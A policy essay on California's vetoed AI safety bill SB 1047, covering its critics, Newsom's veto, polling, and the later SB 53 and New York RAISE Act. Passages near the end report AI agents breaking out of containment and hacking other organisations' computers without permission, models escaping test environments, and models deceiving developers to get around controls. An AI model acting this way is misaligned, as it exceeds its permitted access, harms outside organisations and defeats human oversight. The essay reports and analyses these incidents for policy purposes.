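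Ball opened with a groundskeeper who developed cancer after a broken hose soaked him in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million, later reduced on appeal to $21 million, even though the Environmental Protection Agency considered the chemical an unlikely cause of cancer. Ball saw this as jurors overruling experts, but the case is less clear-cut than he suggested because the experts disagreed. He listed the World Health Organization among the bodies that thought cancer unlikely, although its own cancer research agency had classified the chemical as a probable carcinogen in 2015.

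Most of this history concerns strict liability and private lawsuits. SB 1047 used negligence and let only the Attorney General enforce the developers' safety duties, so it would have produced far fewer cases than Roundup did. Ball acknowledged that negligence is more lenient, but in a reply to readers on Hyperdimensional, he predicted that enterprising lawyers would eventually stretch the definitions until "a huge range of normal things" counted as critical harms.

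### Agencies that look for work

Ball and the economist Tyler Cowen also warned that a new regulator will look for things to regulate, according to the *Guide to SB 1047*. The Foundation for American Innovation also objected to the Division's funding, arguing that an agency funded by fees from the industry it oversees is less accountable to voters and easier for that industry to capture.

The August amendments removed the Division and its fees, but Ball still doubted the Government Operations Agency. He compared it to an office that runs payroll and IT for other departments and lacks the knowledge and culture to regulate frontier technology. He thought doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups that AI might replace could use the agency's guidance to restrict AI for their own benefit. Or officials could publish harmless flowcharts and companies could tick the boxes, which would falsely reassure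 everyone shortly before a disaster.

Ball also worried about the binding rules for auditors. If the agency required audits to include data on how people were using a model, no open-source developer could pass one, because it cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Earlier on the same podcast, Calvin, speaking for the sponsors, had described the rules as narrow ones about how to conduct a fair audit. The bill's text gave Ball's example some support, since it did not expressly prevent such a rule. However, the rule would have needed approval from the nine-member Board, which included one member from the open-source community. Ball said the revisions had made him significantly less worried about the agency.

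### One state and the whole country

Reason warned that "California radicals could dictate the nation's future". The complaint was unusual for libertarians, who often praise competition between states as a check on bad laws. They argued that developers do not train a separate model for each state, so if California required a safety plan before training, the rule would affect everyone who used the model, including people who could not vote for California's legislators.

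Ball went furthest, saying that Brussels and Sacramento had both discovered they could regulate technology for the entire West. He expected Texas to resist and mentioned a "national divorce". Calvin replied that the United States is a federation and Congress can override a state law at any time. He had worked in the Senate for a year and did not think it was good at keeping up with an exponential technology.

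This objection had little to do with liability. Ball and From the New World agreed that California should not decide, but they favored nearly opposite federal policies. Ball said that a simplified federal version of SB 1047 "could basically get the job done" for the next few years. From the New World proposed that federal law override the states and shield model developers from liability for what users do, much as existing law protects websites from liability for what their users post.

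### Supporters with market sympathies

Some people who usually favour markets supported the bill. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader who campaigns against federal shipping restrictions, thought it demanded very little. He wrote in his newsletter post *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that its safeguards mostly amounted to having a safety policy, disclosing it and following it. Scott Alexander, a blogger with many libertarian readers, also supported the bill and gave the supporters' account of the political fight in *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

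Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, changed his view of the bill as its text changed. He leaned towards it in May, but later nearly withdrew his support because he thought one version gave a state board too much power. His support recovered after amendments turned the bill mainly into a duty to publish safety plans. He even thought the $10 million threshold for fine-tuning was too high, because he believed companies that build and sell AI agents should share responsibility with the developer of the underlying model.

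Calvin's argument best suited to free-market listeners was that liability costs a company little if the feared disaster never happens, whereas licensing imposes costs on everyone from the start. He also warned that if opponents defeated the bill, a few national security officials might respond to a real scare by writing something like a Patriot Act for AI in private, without the year of public debate that had improved SB 1047. Ball agreed that this was the main risk of his own position, and admitted that he had not seen a good classical liberal plan for governing AI with human-level abilities in every area.

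The economist Robin Hanson had proposed a liability scheme from within the free-market tradition in 2023, a year before the bill existed. In *Foom Liability*, Hanson considered an AI that rapidly improves itself and escapes its owners' control, which people in the field call "foom". He thought this unlikely, but suggested making owners strictly liable for certain harms, with extra damages for accidents that resembled the first stages of it. His formula was

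D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is what the owner pays and H is the harm to the victims. M and F are numbers for lawmakers to choose, with M above zero and F above one. N counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm, such as the AI improving itself, deceiving people or resisting its owner's control.

If lawmakers set M at $1 million and F at 3, and an AI does $5 million of damage, the owner pays $6 million when there were no warning signs. With four warning signs, the owner pays 81 times as much, or $486 million, and with all eight, about $39 billion. Owners would have a strong financial reason to prevent even small accidents of the most worrying kind. The scheme is market-friendly in that it needs no audits, safety plans or new agency, but it would have been far harsher than SB 1047 on a developer whose model went wrong despite reasonable care.

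### Whether a pure liability bill would have satisfied the critics

A version of SB 1047 reduced to one rule would make a developer pay if it carelessly built or released a model that materially enabled a critical harm. It would require no protocols or audits, create no agency, and allow no court orders before harm occurred.

| Objection | Mainly aimed at | Would the one-rule bill remove it? |
|---|---|---|
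| Safety findings before training | Duties | Yes |
| Fees, guidance and a growing agency | Oversight | Yes |
| Rules for auditors that open models might fail | Duties | Yes |
| Penalties for procedural mistakes that hurt nobody | Duties | Yes |
| A cost threshold that treats similar models differently | Coverage | Only if it covered every developer |
| Developers answer for other people's misuse | Liability | No |
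| Judges and juries decide what was careful | Liability | No |
| One state sets the rule for the country | Jurisdiction | No |

The one-rule bill would have answered about half of the objections, but not the ones that critics treated as fundamental. The August coalition had explicitly rejected reasonable care. NetChoice objected to holding developers responsible for misuse, and From the New World argued for immunity. R Street had spoken well of tort liability and might have tolerated the bill, but it could also have said that the courts already made such a rule unnecessary.

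The Foundation for American Innovation would have been even unhappier with a pure liability bill. It had written in May that SB 1047 would be "perfectly sensible" if it only required testing and reporting for the largest models, and it praised the whistleblower protections. A pure liability bill would have dropped those parts and kept the liability provision, which the foundation found "ethically dubious". Ball had similar preferences. After the veto, he told Rozenshtein and Frazier that transparency about safety plans was a good idea, and that whistleblower protection and perhaps audits were also worth keeping. He wanted the public to know more about what the laboratories knew before anyone wrote firmer rules.

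In early 2025 Ball considered how a better liability rule might work. He now thought that negligence law probably applied to AI already, so leaving the law unchanged was the riskiest course for developers. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he suggested that industry or an independent body could write best practices, and that any company following them would be safe from suits. He admitted to a reader that this was "not that different" from SB 1047. The important difference was that a court applying the bill could have found a developer careless even if it did what its competitors did, whereas Ball's safe harbour would have protected any company that followed the best practices.

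One of Ball's readers asked why companies with money at stake should be able to write the standard that decides whether they were careless. Ball also favoured letting developers and customers divide risks by contract, and readers objected that the victim of a cyberattack has signed no contract with the developer. He conceded that contracts would not handle catastrophes, but doubted that liability would either, because managers tend to ignore risks that would bankrupt the firm anyway. He suggested that a shared insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's might eventually be the answer.

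If Ball was right about managers, then liability, the standard free-market alternative to regulation, works worst for the harms SB 1047 covered. That is an argument for acting before harm occurs, an approach that other critics of the bill disliked even more than lawsuits.

Others still preferred ordinary law. A year after the veto, AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* (2025) argued that states should hold organisations responsible for negligence, fraud and discrimination in the same way whether or not they had used AI. The article addressed laws like Colorado's, not SB 1047, but its principle would count against any AI-specific negligence statute, however short. By then some opponents of state rules wanted a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The law professor Kevin Frazier, who in October 2024 had challenged Congress to prove it could act, argued for one, partly to prevent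 a patchwork of liability rules. Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, answered that a moratorium would leave a "regulatory vacuum" where accountability had begun to develop.

Ball was friendlier to Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which required large developers to publish their safety frameworks. In August 2025 he wrote that its drafters had shown some restraint and a respect for technical reality. The bill kept the transparency he had wanted to save and contained no duty of reasonable care.

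## Why Governor Newsom vetoed the bill

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, a day before the deadline for his decision. He had said little publicly about the bill while legislators worked on it, but he had made his doubts about regulating AI fairly clear. At an AI event in San Francisco in late May, he warned that over-regulating could put California in a "perilous position". On 17 September, with the bill awaiting his decision, he told a Salesforce conference that the bill could have an "outsized impact" and a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. He contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones and said, "I can't solve for everything."

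### Pressure from Congress

Zoe Lofgren, who represented San Jose and was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener about the bill on 7 August, acknowledging that members of Congress seldom comment on state legislation. Lofgren (2024) argued that the tests and standards the bill depended on barely existed, and that there was little scientific evidence of AI causing mass casualties. She thought the bill neglected discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes, which were already hurting people. She also expected it to lead companies to stop releasing open models, and cited a July federal report that advised the government to monitor such models but not to restrict them yet.

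Her claim that firms would have to "adhere to voluntary guidance" that nobody had written was out of date, because since June the bill had required developers only to consider official guidance. She was right that no standard test could reliably show whether a developer's model could cause a critical harm. Wiener replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), that innovation and public safety were "complementary".

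On 15 August, before the Assembly had voted on the bill, Lofgren and seven other California Democrats asked Newsom to veto it. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called the request "a rare move". The eight wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI's risks were "still in their infancy", as quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024).

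Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, whose district was in San Francisco, joined them a day later. She said many in Congress thought the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", according to the copy of her statement on Longterm Wiki.

Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote again on 19 August, this time to Robert Rivas, the Speaker of the state Assembly, with a copy to Newsom. Having seen the August amendments, they called the new public reporting requirements a positive change and supported the whistleblower protections, but they still wanted the legislature to reject the bill.

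To stop people from using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, they recommended federal controls on the physical tools needed to build them. Such controls would help, since someone with instructions for making a pathogen still needs a laboratory, but they wouldn't prevent cyberattacks, which the bill also listed as critical harms. Lofgren and Eshoo added that a model barred in California could be released in another state and reach Californians over the internet. This was a fair point about any state law, though in 2024 most companies able to train such a model wanted to do business in California.

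They also argued that Congress should take the lead. They had defended California's privacy and clean-air laws against federal preemption, but believed AI was different because it affected the whole country and would require international agreements. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, found it surprising that members of Congress who were "mired in gridlock on federal AI regulation" would try to obstruct a state.

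### Letters from business groups and supporters

Business groups quickly drew on the congressional letters. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited Lofgren and Khanna when it asked for a veto, and the coalition that included the R Street Institute cited the letter of 15 August. More trade associations asked for a veto on 30 August in SIIA's *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024), which warned of damage to innovation, California's economy and national security. These were familiar complaints from industry, but a Democratic governor would have found them harder to dismiss once senior Democrats from his own state were making similar ones.

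Supporters lobbied Newsom too. In September he heard from more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women, and more than 125 people from the film and television industry. The actors and writers had been fighting the studios over AI since the 2023 strikes, and their support broadened the bill's coalition beyond the researchers who had started it.

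### The opinion polls

Both sides also commissioned polls. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation, ran three in California.

| Commissioned by | Respondents | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July 2024 | Californians | 59% | 20% |
| AI Policy Institute, early August | Californians | 65% | 25% |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | Californians | 70% | 13% |
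| Economic Security Project, through YouGov | Registered voters nationwide | 78% | |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Californians | 28% | 46% |

The institute's margins of error were between four and five percentage points, so sampling error cannot explain why the Chamber found so much less support, but the difference in wording can. The institute told people that the bill would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions. The Chamber told them that a new state agency would determine how companies could develop AI models, and that small startups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying bureaucrats. It added that some people expected companies and jobs to leave California.

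Supporters called the Chamber's question badly biased, with good reason. The threat of fines was misleading because hardly any small startup could have trained a covered model. The institute's description was much more accurate, but it mentioned no costs, and people rarely object to a safety test if they haven't heard what it might cost.

A poll by David Binder Research for the Center for AI Safety had the same limitation. It found that 77% of Californians supported requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks, but the question was about that general principle, not SB 1047. Most respondents had probably never thought about the bill before a pollster described it. The polls are decent evidence that Californians liked the general idea of AI safety rules, but they give little reason to think many would have held a veto against Newsom.

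### The reasons Newsom gave

In his three-page veto message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) began by pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected mainly that the bill picked out models by their cost and computing power instead of evaluating "the system's actual risks". He worried that a law covering only the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

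Newsom also objected that the bill ignored how people used AI, including whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wrote that the bill applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

His remaining objection was about evidence. He refused to settle for a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but presumably meant a study of how quickly AI systems were gaining abilities and when they might become dangerous. On the day of the veto, he announced that Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047, and other experts would help produce such a study, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

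Newsom nonetheless accepted much of Wiener's argument. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted." He wanted "severe consequences for bad actors" that were "clear and enforceable". He also directly rejected the argument from OpenAI, Lofgren and several trade groups that the subject should be left to the federal government, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress failed to act. Lofgren praised the veto anyway, and repeated in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the federal government should handle the issue.

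Newsom's message did not mention reasonable care, liability for other people's misuse, injunctions, startups or open-source models, although opponents had spent months arguing about them. He mentioned the Board of Frontier Models once, while describing the bill, and did not object to the board. He had talked about open source at the Salesforce conference less than two weeks earlier, so its absence from the message does not mean he was satisfied with how the bill treated it. But the message is not evidence that he judged the liability rule too harsh.

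### Whether the reasons fit together

Senator Scott Wiener complained in a statement that Newsom was criticising the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He also said he would have welcomed the governor's criticisms while there was still time to amend the text.

| Newsom's objection | Change it calls for | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models may be as dangerous | Cover models by capability | Wider law |
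| Basic functions face strict standards | Exempt harmless models or uses | Lighter law |
| The bill ignores how people use AI | Regulate high-risk uses | Lighter for developers, heavier for users |
| No trajectory analysis | Study AI's progress before legislating | Later law |

The contradiction is less serious than Wiener suggested. Any simple threshold will miss some dangerous models and include some harmless ones. Newsom could consistently object to both errors and ask for a law based directly on how dangerous a model is, which would cover dangerous models that the bill missed and exempt harmless ones that it included.

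A law that regulates models by how dangerous they are is hard to write, because someone has to test a model to find out whether it is dangerous. Suppose a serious test for help with biological weapons costs $200,000. Testing five models above a compute threshold would cost $1 million. Testing 1,000 smaller ones would cost $200 million, and startups would have to pay for much of it. The bill used model size to decide which developers had to run tests, and test results to decide whether a model could be released. Newsom criticised the use of size but did not mention the use of test results.

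The February draft, which included a performance test and an exemption for harmless models, was closer to what Newsom described, but both provisions were gone by the end of June. The bill that reached him relied so heavily on model size largely because legislators had been trying to answer objections.

Newsom's example of specialised models identified a real gap in SB 1047, but a narrower remedy was available. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models, but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. SB 1047 had no lower threshold of this kind, and adding a paragraph to create one could have filled most of the gap.

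His point about basic functions was weaker. A shop that used a covered model to answer questions about its opening hours would have had no duties under the bill. Those duties would have fallen on the developer, because the same model might also help someone attack a power grid, and the developer could not know in advance who would ask for what. Newsom's list of high-risk environments, critical decisions and sensitive data is a sensible guide to where a biased or unreliable system could hurt people, but it is not much use against somebody who downloads a model to do harm.

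Zvi Mowshowitz found Newsom's call for safety protocols especially hard to reconcile with the veto, since they were the core of the bill. Newsom could have answered that he wanted protocols for the right models, not just the most expensive ones, but the veto left California with no such requirement for any model.

### Whether the bill lacked evidence

Newsom's wish for more evidence was reasonable, because even Anthropic admitted that nobody yet knew what a good safety plan looked like. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in evidence, given the scientists who had helped with it. But equally eminent scientists opposed the bill, so their expertise doesn't settle the matter.

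A better reply is that the bill would have produced some of the evidence Newsom was asking for. Without its rules on publication and incident reports, experts studying the trajectory of AI depend largely on what companies choose to reveal. Newsom pointed to guidance the federal AI Safety Institute was developing, but the institute could not require companies to hand over models or test results.

Lofgren's version of the argument, that the risks were hypothetical, looks weaker now in one respect. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for Mission Local that OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Systems from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' computers without permission. These incidents caused nothing close to mass casualties or $500 million of damage. But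 a model acting without much human oversight was one of the dangers that SB 1047 would have required developers to assess, and some of its opponents had dismissed it as science fiction.

### Size as a measure of danger, two years later

The strongest evidence for Newsom's main objection came in December 2026 from Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) noted that some of the models below that figure had set new performance records. Kaplan credited rapid progress in algorithms.

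SB 1047 would have covered none of the models below that figure, even though Anthropic was one of the few firms most people in 2024 expected the bill to regulate.

The threshold might still have covered Anthropic's largest models. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, commenter Vladimir Nesov guessed that the company's Mythos and Fable models had used more than 10^26 operations. That is an outsider's estimate, and Kaplan's disclosure showed that outsiders had often guessed too high. According to the original post, Anthropic clarified that its count included reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward. This makes the comparison with the bill fairly direct, because the bill's threshold applied to all the computing used in training.

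If Nesov is right, supporters could say that the threshold would have caught some of the most capable models when they first appeared, as intended. But it would have missed other frontier models, and a competitor could later have used less computing to match the ones it caught.

The models that would have fallen below the bill's threshold were general-purpose ones from a very well-funded laboratory, not the smaller, specialised models Newsom had expected to cause problems. He was right that size was an unreliable guide to risk, but mainly because large companies were becoming more efficient. Supporters of the February draft had foreseen this problem.

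Other technical measures have similar weaknesses. OpenAI's chief scientist proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss usually means a better model. But Radar Digital reported from Kaplan's data that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index despite having almost the same loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, yet scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan proposed combining tests of finished models with other evidence, such as how well they can evade monitoring. This is close to Newsom's idea of judging a system by its actual risks, and it would require a great deal of testing.

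### Whether the power to revise the threshold would have helped

SB 1047 did allow for technical progress, which Newsom's message did not acknowledge, by letting the Government Operations Agency lower the compute threshold. But the agency could not touch the $100 million cost floor, so how far it could have reached depended on the price of computing:

| Price of 10^26 operations | Training run that costs $100 million |
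|---|---|
| $50 million | 2 × 10^26 operations |
| $100 million | 10^26 operations |
| $150 million | About 6.7 × 10^25 operations |
| $200 million | 5 × 10^25 operations |

If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the illustrative price used earlier, lowering the threshold would have added no new models. If they cost $150 million, it would have added models trained with between about 6.7 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. These might have included a few of the Claude models, but according to backslashN, Anthropic had said that many of them used "considerably less" than 10^26. The change might also have come too late, since the agency could have waited until January 2027 to issue its first update, after all of these models had come out.

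Only the legislature could have fixed this, by lowering the cost floor or bringing back the performance test. That test would have covered every Claude model that matched a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations, whatever it cost. By 2026 it would probably also have covered many cheap models from small developers, as critics had warned. Replacing the test with the cost floor reassured startups more than any other change, but it was also the main reason the law would have become obsolete.

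Newsom's later choices suggest that size was not a decisive objection for him. In 2025 he signed SB 53, which also used a threshold of 10^26 operations. Legislators had considered letting the Attorney General adjust which developers SB 53 covered, but replaced this power with an annual report to the legislature recommending changes, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due on 1 January 2027. Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was "designed to be updated", but SB 1047 would have let state officials revise its compute threshold without a new statute.

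### Other explanations for the veto

Newsom's stated reasons do not fully account for the veto, so people have looked for others. The best-documented outside influence is Lofgren. In his veto message, Newsom praised federal work "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", the same eight words Lofgren had used in her August letter to Wiener. At the Salesforce conference, he had also drawn her contrast between demonstrable and hypothetical risks. This suggests that her arguments had reached his office, directly or through someone else. Newsom had been warning about over-regulation in May, so her arguments may have given him a way to explain a decision he was already inclined to make.

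Newsom, like Pelosi, called the bill "well-intentioned", but this is weaker evidence of influence, because the trade associations that wrote on 30 August also said so, and politicians say it about many of the bills they oppose. One guess, in an opinion article reposted by Currier, was that the "death knell probably came from" Pelosi. She was a powerful figure in Newsom's party and his home city, so he had reason to take her seriously. But there is no public record of anything she said to him privately, and the Assembly still passed the bill twelve days after her statement.

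The same article reported that Lofgren, Eshoo and Khanna had together received more than $4 million in political contributions from the technology industry, including nearly $1 million from Google. These figures cover the members of Congress, not Newsom. All three represented parts of Silicon Valley, where many of their constituents and potential donors worked in technology, so they might have opposed the bill to defend local interests even without the donations. One of Newsom's close advisers was reportedly hired by a16z, which is more direct evidence of access to the governor, though not of what the adviser achieved.

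Some people suspected that Newsom was thinking about a presidential campaign and did not want to offend technology donors, but no known statement from him or his staff supports this. A veto also wasn't obviously the better choice for a candidate. In the YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, 80% of registered voters nationwide thought he should sign, although a candidate might care more about a few angry donors than about voters with a mild preference.

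Newsom may also have treated SB 1047 much as he treated other technology bills. Consumer Watchdog, a campaign group, noted that he had also vetoed bills on children's data, on browser settings for refusing data collection and on reporting by self-driving cars. In the same session he signed bills requiring developers to disclose their training data and political committees to disclose their use of AI in advertisements. The group chose its examples to criticise him, and he vetoed roughly one bill in six that year, on many subjects. Still, the list is consistent with a governor willing to regulate the industry in small ways but reluctant to do anything the industry said would threaten its growth. The simplest explanation may be the one he put at the top of his veto message, that most of the leading AI companies were in California.

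By November 2026, Newsom was asking for much stricter regulation. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes his support for recommendations that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the authority to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Under SB 1047, developers would have written their own safety plans, and the Attorney General would have needed a court order to stop them. Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which AI models had escaped from test environments. His change in position could equally mean that he had been waiting for evidence in 2024 or that he found regulation easier to support once the public was frightened.

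## Which parts of the bill later became law

On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, another AI safety bill by Wiener. It required the largest AI developers to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. New York adopted nearly the same rules the following March. Legislators in both states had considered tougher provisions and dropped them, so comparing what they kept with what they dropped gives some idea of which parts of SB 1047 had been politically difficult. The comparison is rough because legislators also drop provisions they come to think are unwise.

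### The governor's expert report

Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047, led the expert study that Newsom had promised when he vetoed the bill, together with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley. Bengio and Lessig, who had signed the letter calling SB 1047 "remarkably light-touch", were among the draft's reviewers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) was published in its final form in June 2025 and did not argue for or against any particular bill.

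Newsom and Lofgren had contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that good policy uses "not only observed harms but also prediction and analysis", including simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other industries. They thought the science of testing AI was too immature to provide the kind of proof that medicine gets from randomised trials. By this standard, a legislature could act on a credible forecast of a disaster that had never happened, as SB 1047's supporters had wanted.

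The experts proposed milder remedies than SB 1047's. They mainly recommended transparency, and one of their examples was the tobacco industry, which had hidden what it knew about smoking and cancer. AI laboratories likewise know more than anyone else about their own models. The experts also recommended protecting whistleblowers and outsiders who test models, under the motto "trust but verify".

The experts wanted a system for reporting incidents because even a well-designed safety policy will miss some harms. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The reports might show whether an existing agency could already deal with a problem or needed new powers. The experts called thresholds "often imperfect but necessary", and said officials should be able to change both the number and the measure it applies to, such as computing power. Their eight principles did not include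 a duty of care, a ban on releasing dangerous models or a shutdown requirement.

### The three laws compared

The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53 and with New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. The SB 53 text is from GovBuddy's *SB 53*, and the amended New York text is from bill S 8828 (New York State Senate, 2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed S 8828 on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828*.

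| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | None | None |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No |
| Published safety plan | Protocol with nine required elements | Framework covering ten topics | Framework covering the same ten topics |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down copies it controls | No requirement | No requirement |
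| Incident deadline | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, plus contractors and advisers working on these risks | Employees responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents | No provision |
| Maximum penalty for a developer's safety violations | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |
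| Regulator | Government Operations Agency and Board of Frontier Models | Office of Emergency Services receives reports | New office in the Department of Financial Services |

In all three, the Attorney General brings the main enforcement suits. SB 53 also kept CalCompute, but only as a plan that begins if the legislature funds it.

SB 53 kept the provisions that let the state check whether a company has told the truth and followed its own plan, but dropped those that would have let someone outside the company decide that the plan was not good enough. Suppose a laboratory's framework says it spends two days testing whether each model can help with biological weapons, while its competitors spend two months. If the laboratory does what it says, it has probably complied with SB 53. Under SB 1047, the Attorney General could have argued that two days fell short of reasonable care and asked a court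 to stop the release.

Both laws echo the bill's duty of care in their opening findings, which say that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but findings do not create a legal duty. Both laws also preserve existing rights and remedies, so victims can still sue for ordinary negligence. New York's law also allows a large developer to argue that somebody else was responsible for the harm.

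SB 53 contains close to half of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. It adopted Anthropic's proposal that the state act before a disaster mainly when a company failed to publish its plan, ignored it or lied about it. It has no equivalent of the other half, which would have made a developer share liability for a catastrophe if its plan fell short of best practice. The new law also gave Anthropic much of what Wiener had refused it in August 2024. It allows 15 days for most incident reports, has no customer checks for computing clusters and no catch-all category of harm, and excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

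### Who has to comply

SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. SB 1047 used the same figure but also set a minimum training cost. A developer of a frontier model has the full set of duties under SB 53 only if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still report incidents, follow the whistleblower rules and publish a short report on matters such as the model's languages and intended uses.

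The later law protects startups more firmly than SB 1047 would have, but in a way that partly undermines its purpose. A company that had raised $10 billion from investors but had almost no sales could train the most powerful model in the world without publishing a safety framework. It would also be exempt from the law's civil penalty, which applies only to large frontier developers, as does New York's main penalty.

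A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the companies that can be fined. SB 1047's lowest cap on fines for a newly trained model was about ten times as high. A company might still care about the publicity, or about how a proven violation could affect a later lawsuit.

Kaplan's disclosure about Claude is also relevant to SB 53, which does not require a transparency report for a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable the model is. Only the legislature can change that threshold.

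### What SB 53 lost on the way

Legislators expanded SB 53 before narrowing it. The Senate passed it 37–0 when it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener then added rules on safety plans and incidents, drawing on the expert report. In July, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give an AI auditing industry time to develop. It also proposed making developers disclose whether they could shut down their models, without requiring them to have that ability.

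Most of the retreat came in amendments dated 5 September, less than a month before Newsom signed SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote in its September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that the amendments were meant to "address opposition concerns".

| | Earlier in summer 2025 | Enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue of a "large" developer | Above $100 million | Above $500 million |
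| Changing who is covered | Attorney General, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Risks from models used inside the company | Assessments published | Summaries sent confidentially to the state |
| Stolen model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
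| Ability to shut a model down | Disclosed | No requirement |

At least one change, however, broadened the bill's definition of a catastrophe. The July text required more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, and the enacted text lowered the casualty threshold to 50.

The removal of the audit requirement is the best evidence that outside checking was politically difficult. The experts had emphasised independent evaluation, and the committee had postponed the requirement for more than four years, but it was still dropped. Anthropic praised the bill for putting "trust but verify" into practice, but without audits the state mostly has to trust what companies publish, unless an employee comes forward.

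SB 53 also requires companies to report a narrower set of incidents than SB 1047 would have. If a thief copies a model's weights, the company generally doesn't have to report the theft until someone is hurt, which could be months after the thief starts misusing the weights. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft had demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

The same amendments help explain why, as Mission Local reported, SB 53 did not cover the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into other organisations' computers. The July text covered any loss of control that damaged property, but the enacted text requires death or bodily injury. It separately covers models that deceive their developers to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of catastrophe. SB 1047 would have covered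 models acting on their own in ways no user had requested, provided the incident increased the risk of critical harm. A company could have disputed whether an incident met that condition, but could not have ignored it merely because nobody had been injured.

### Who supported and opposed SB 53

Anthropic, which had never quite endorsed SB 1047, supported SB 53. It told legislators that SB 53 avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It also argued that without a law, a laboratory might cut back its safety work or disclosures to keep up with rivals, while a common rule would hold all of them to what they had promised. Other companies were less enthusiastic. Shen and Lim, in *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, described the industry as divided and noted that even Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard.

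Two of SB 1047's sponsors, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, sponsored the new bill with the Secure AI Project. Labour unions and the University of California also supported it.

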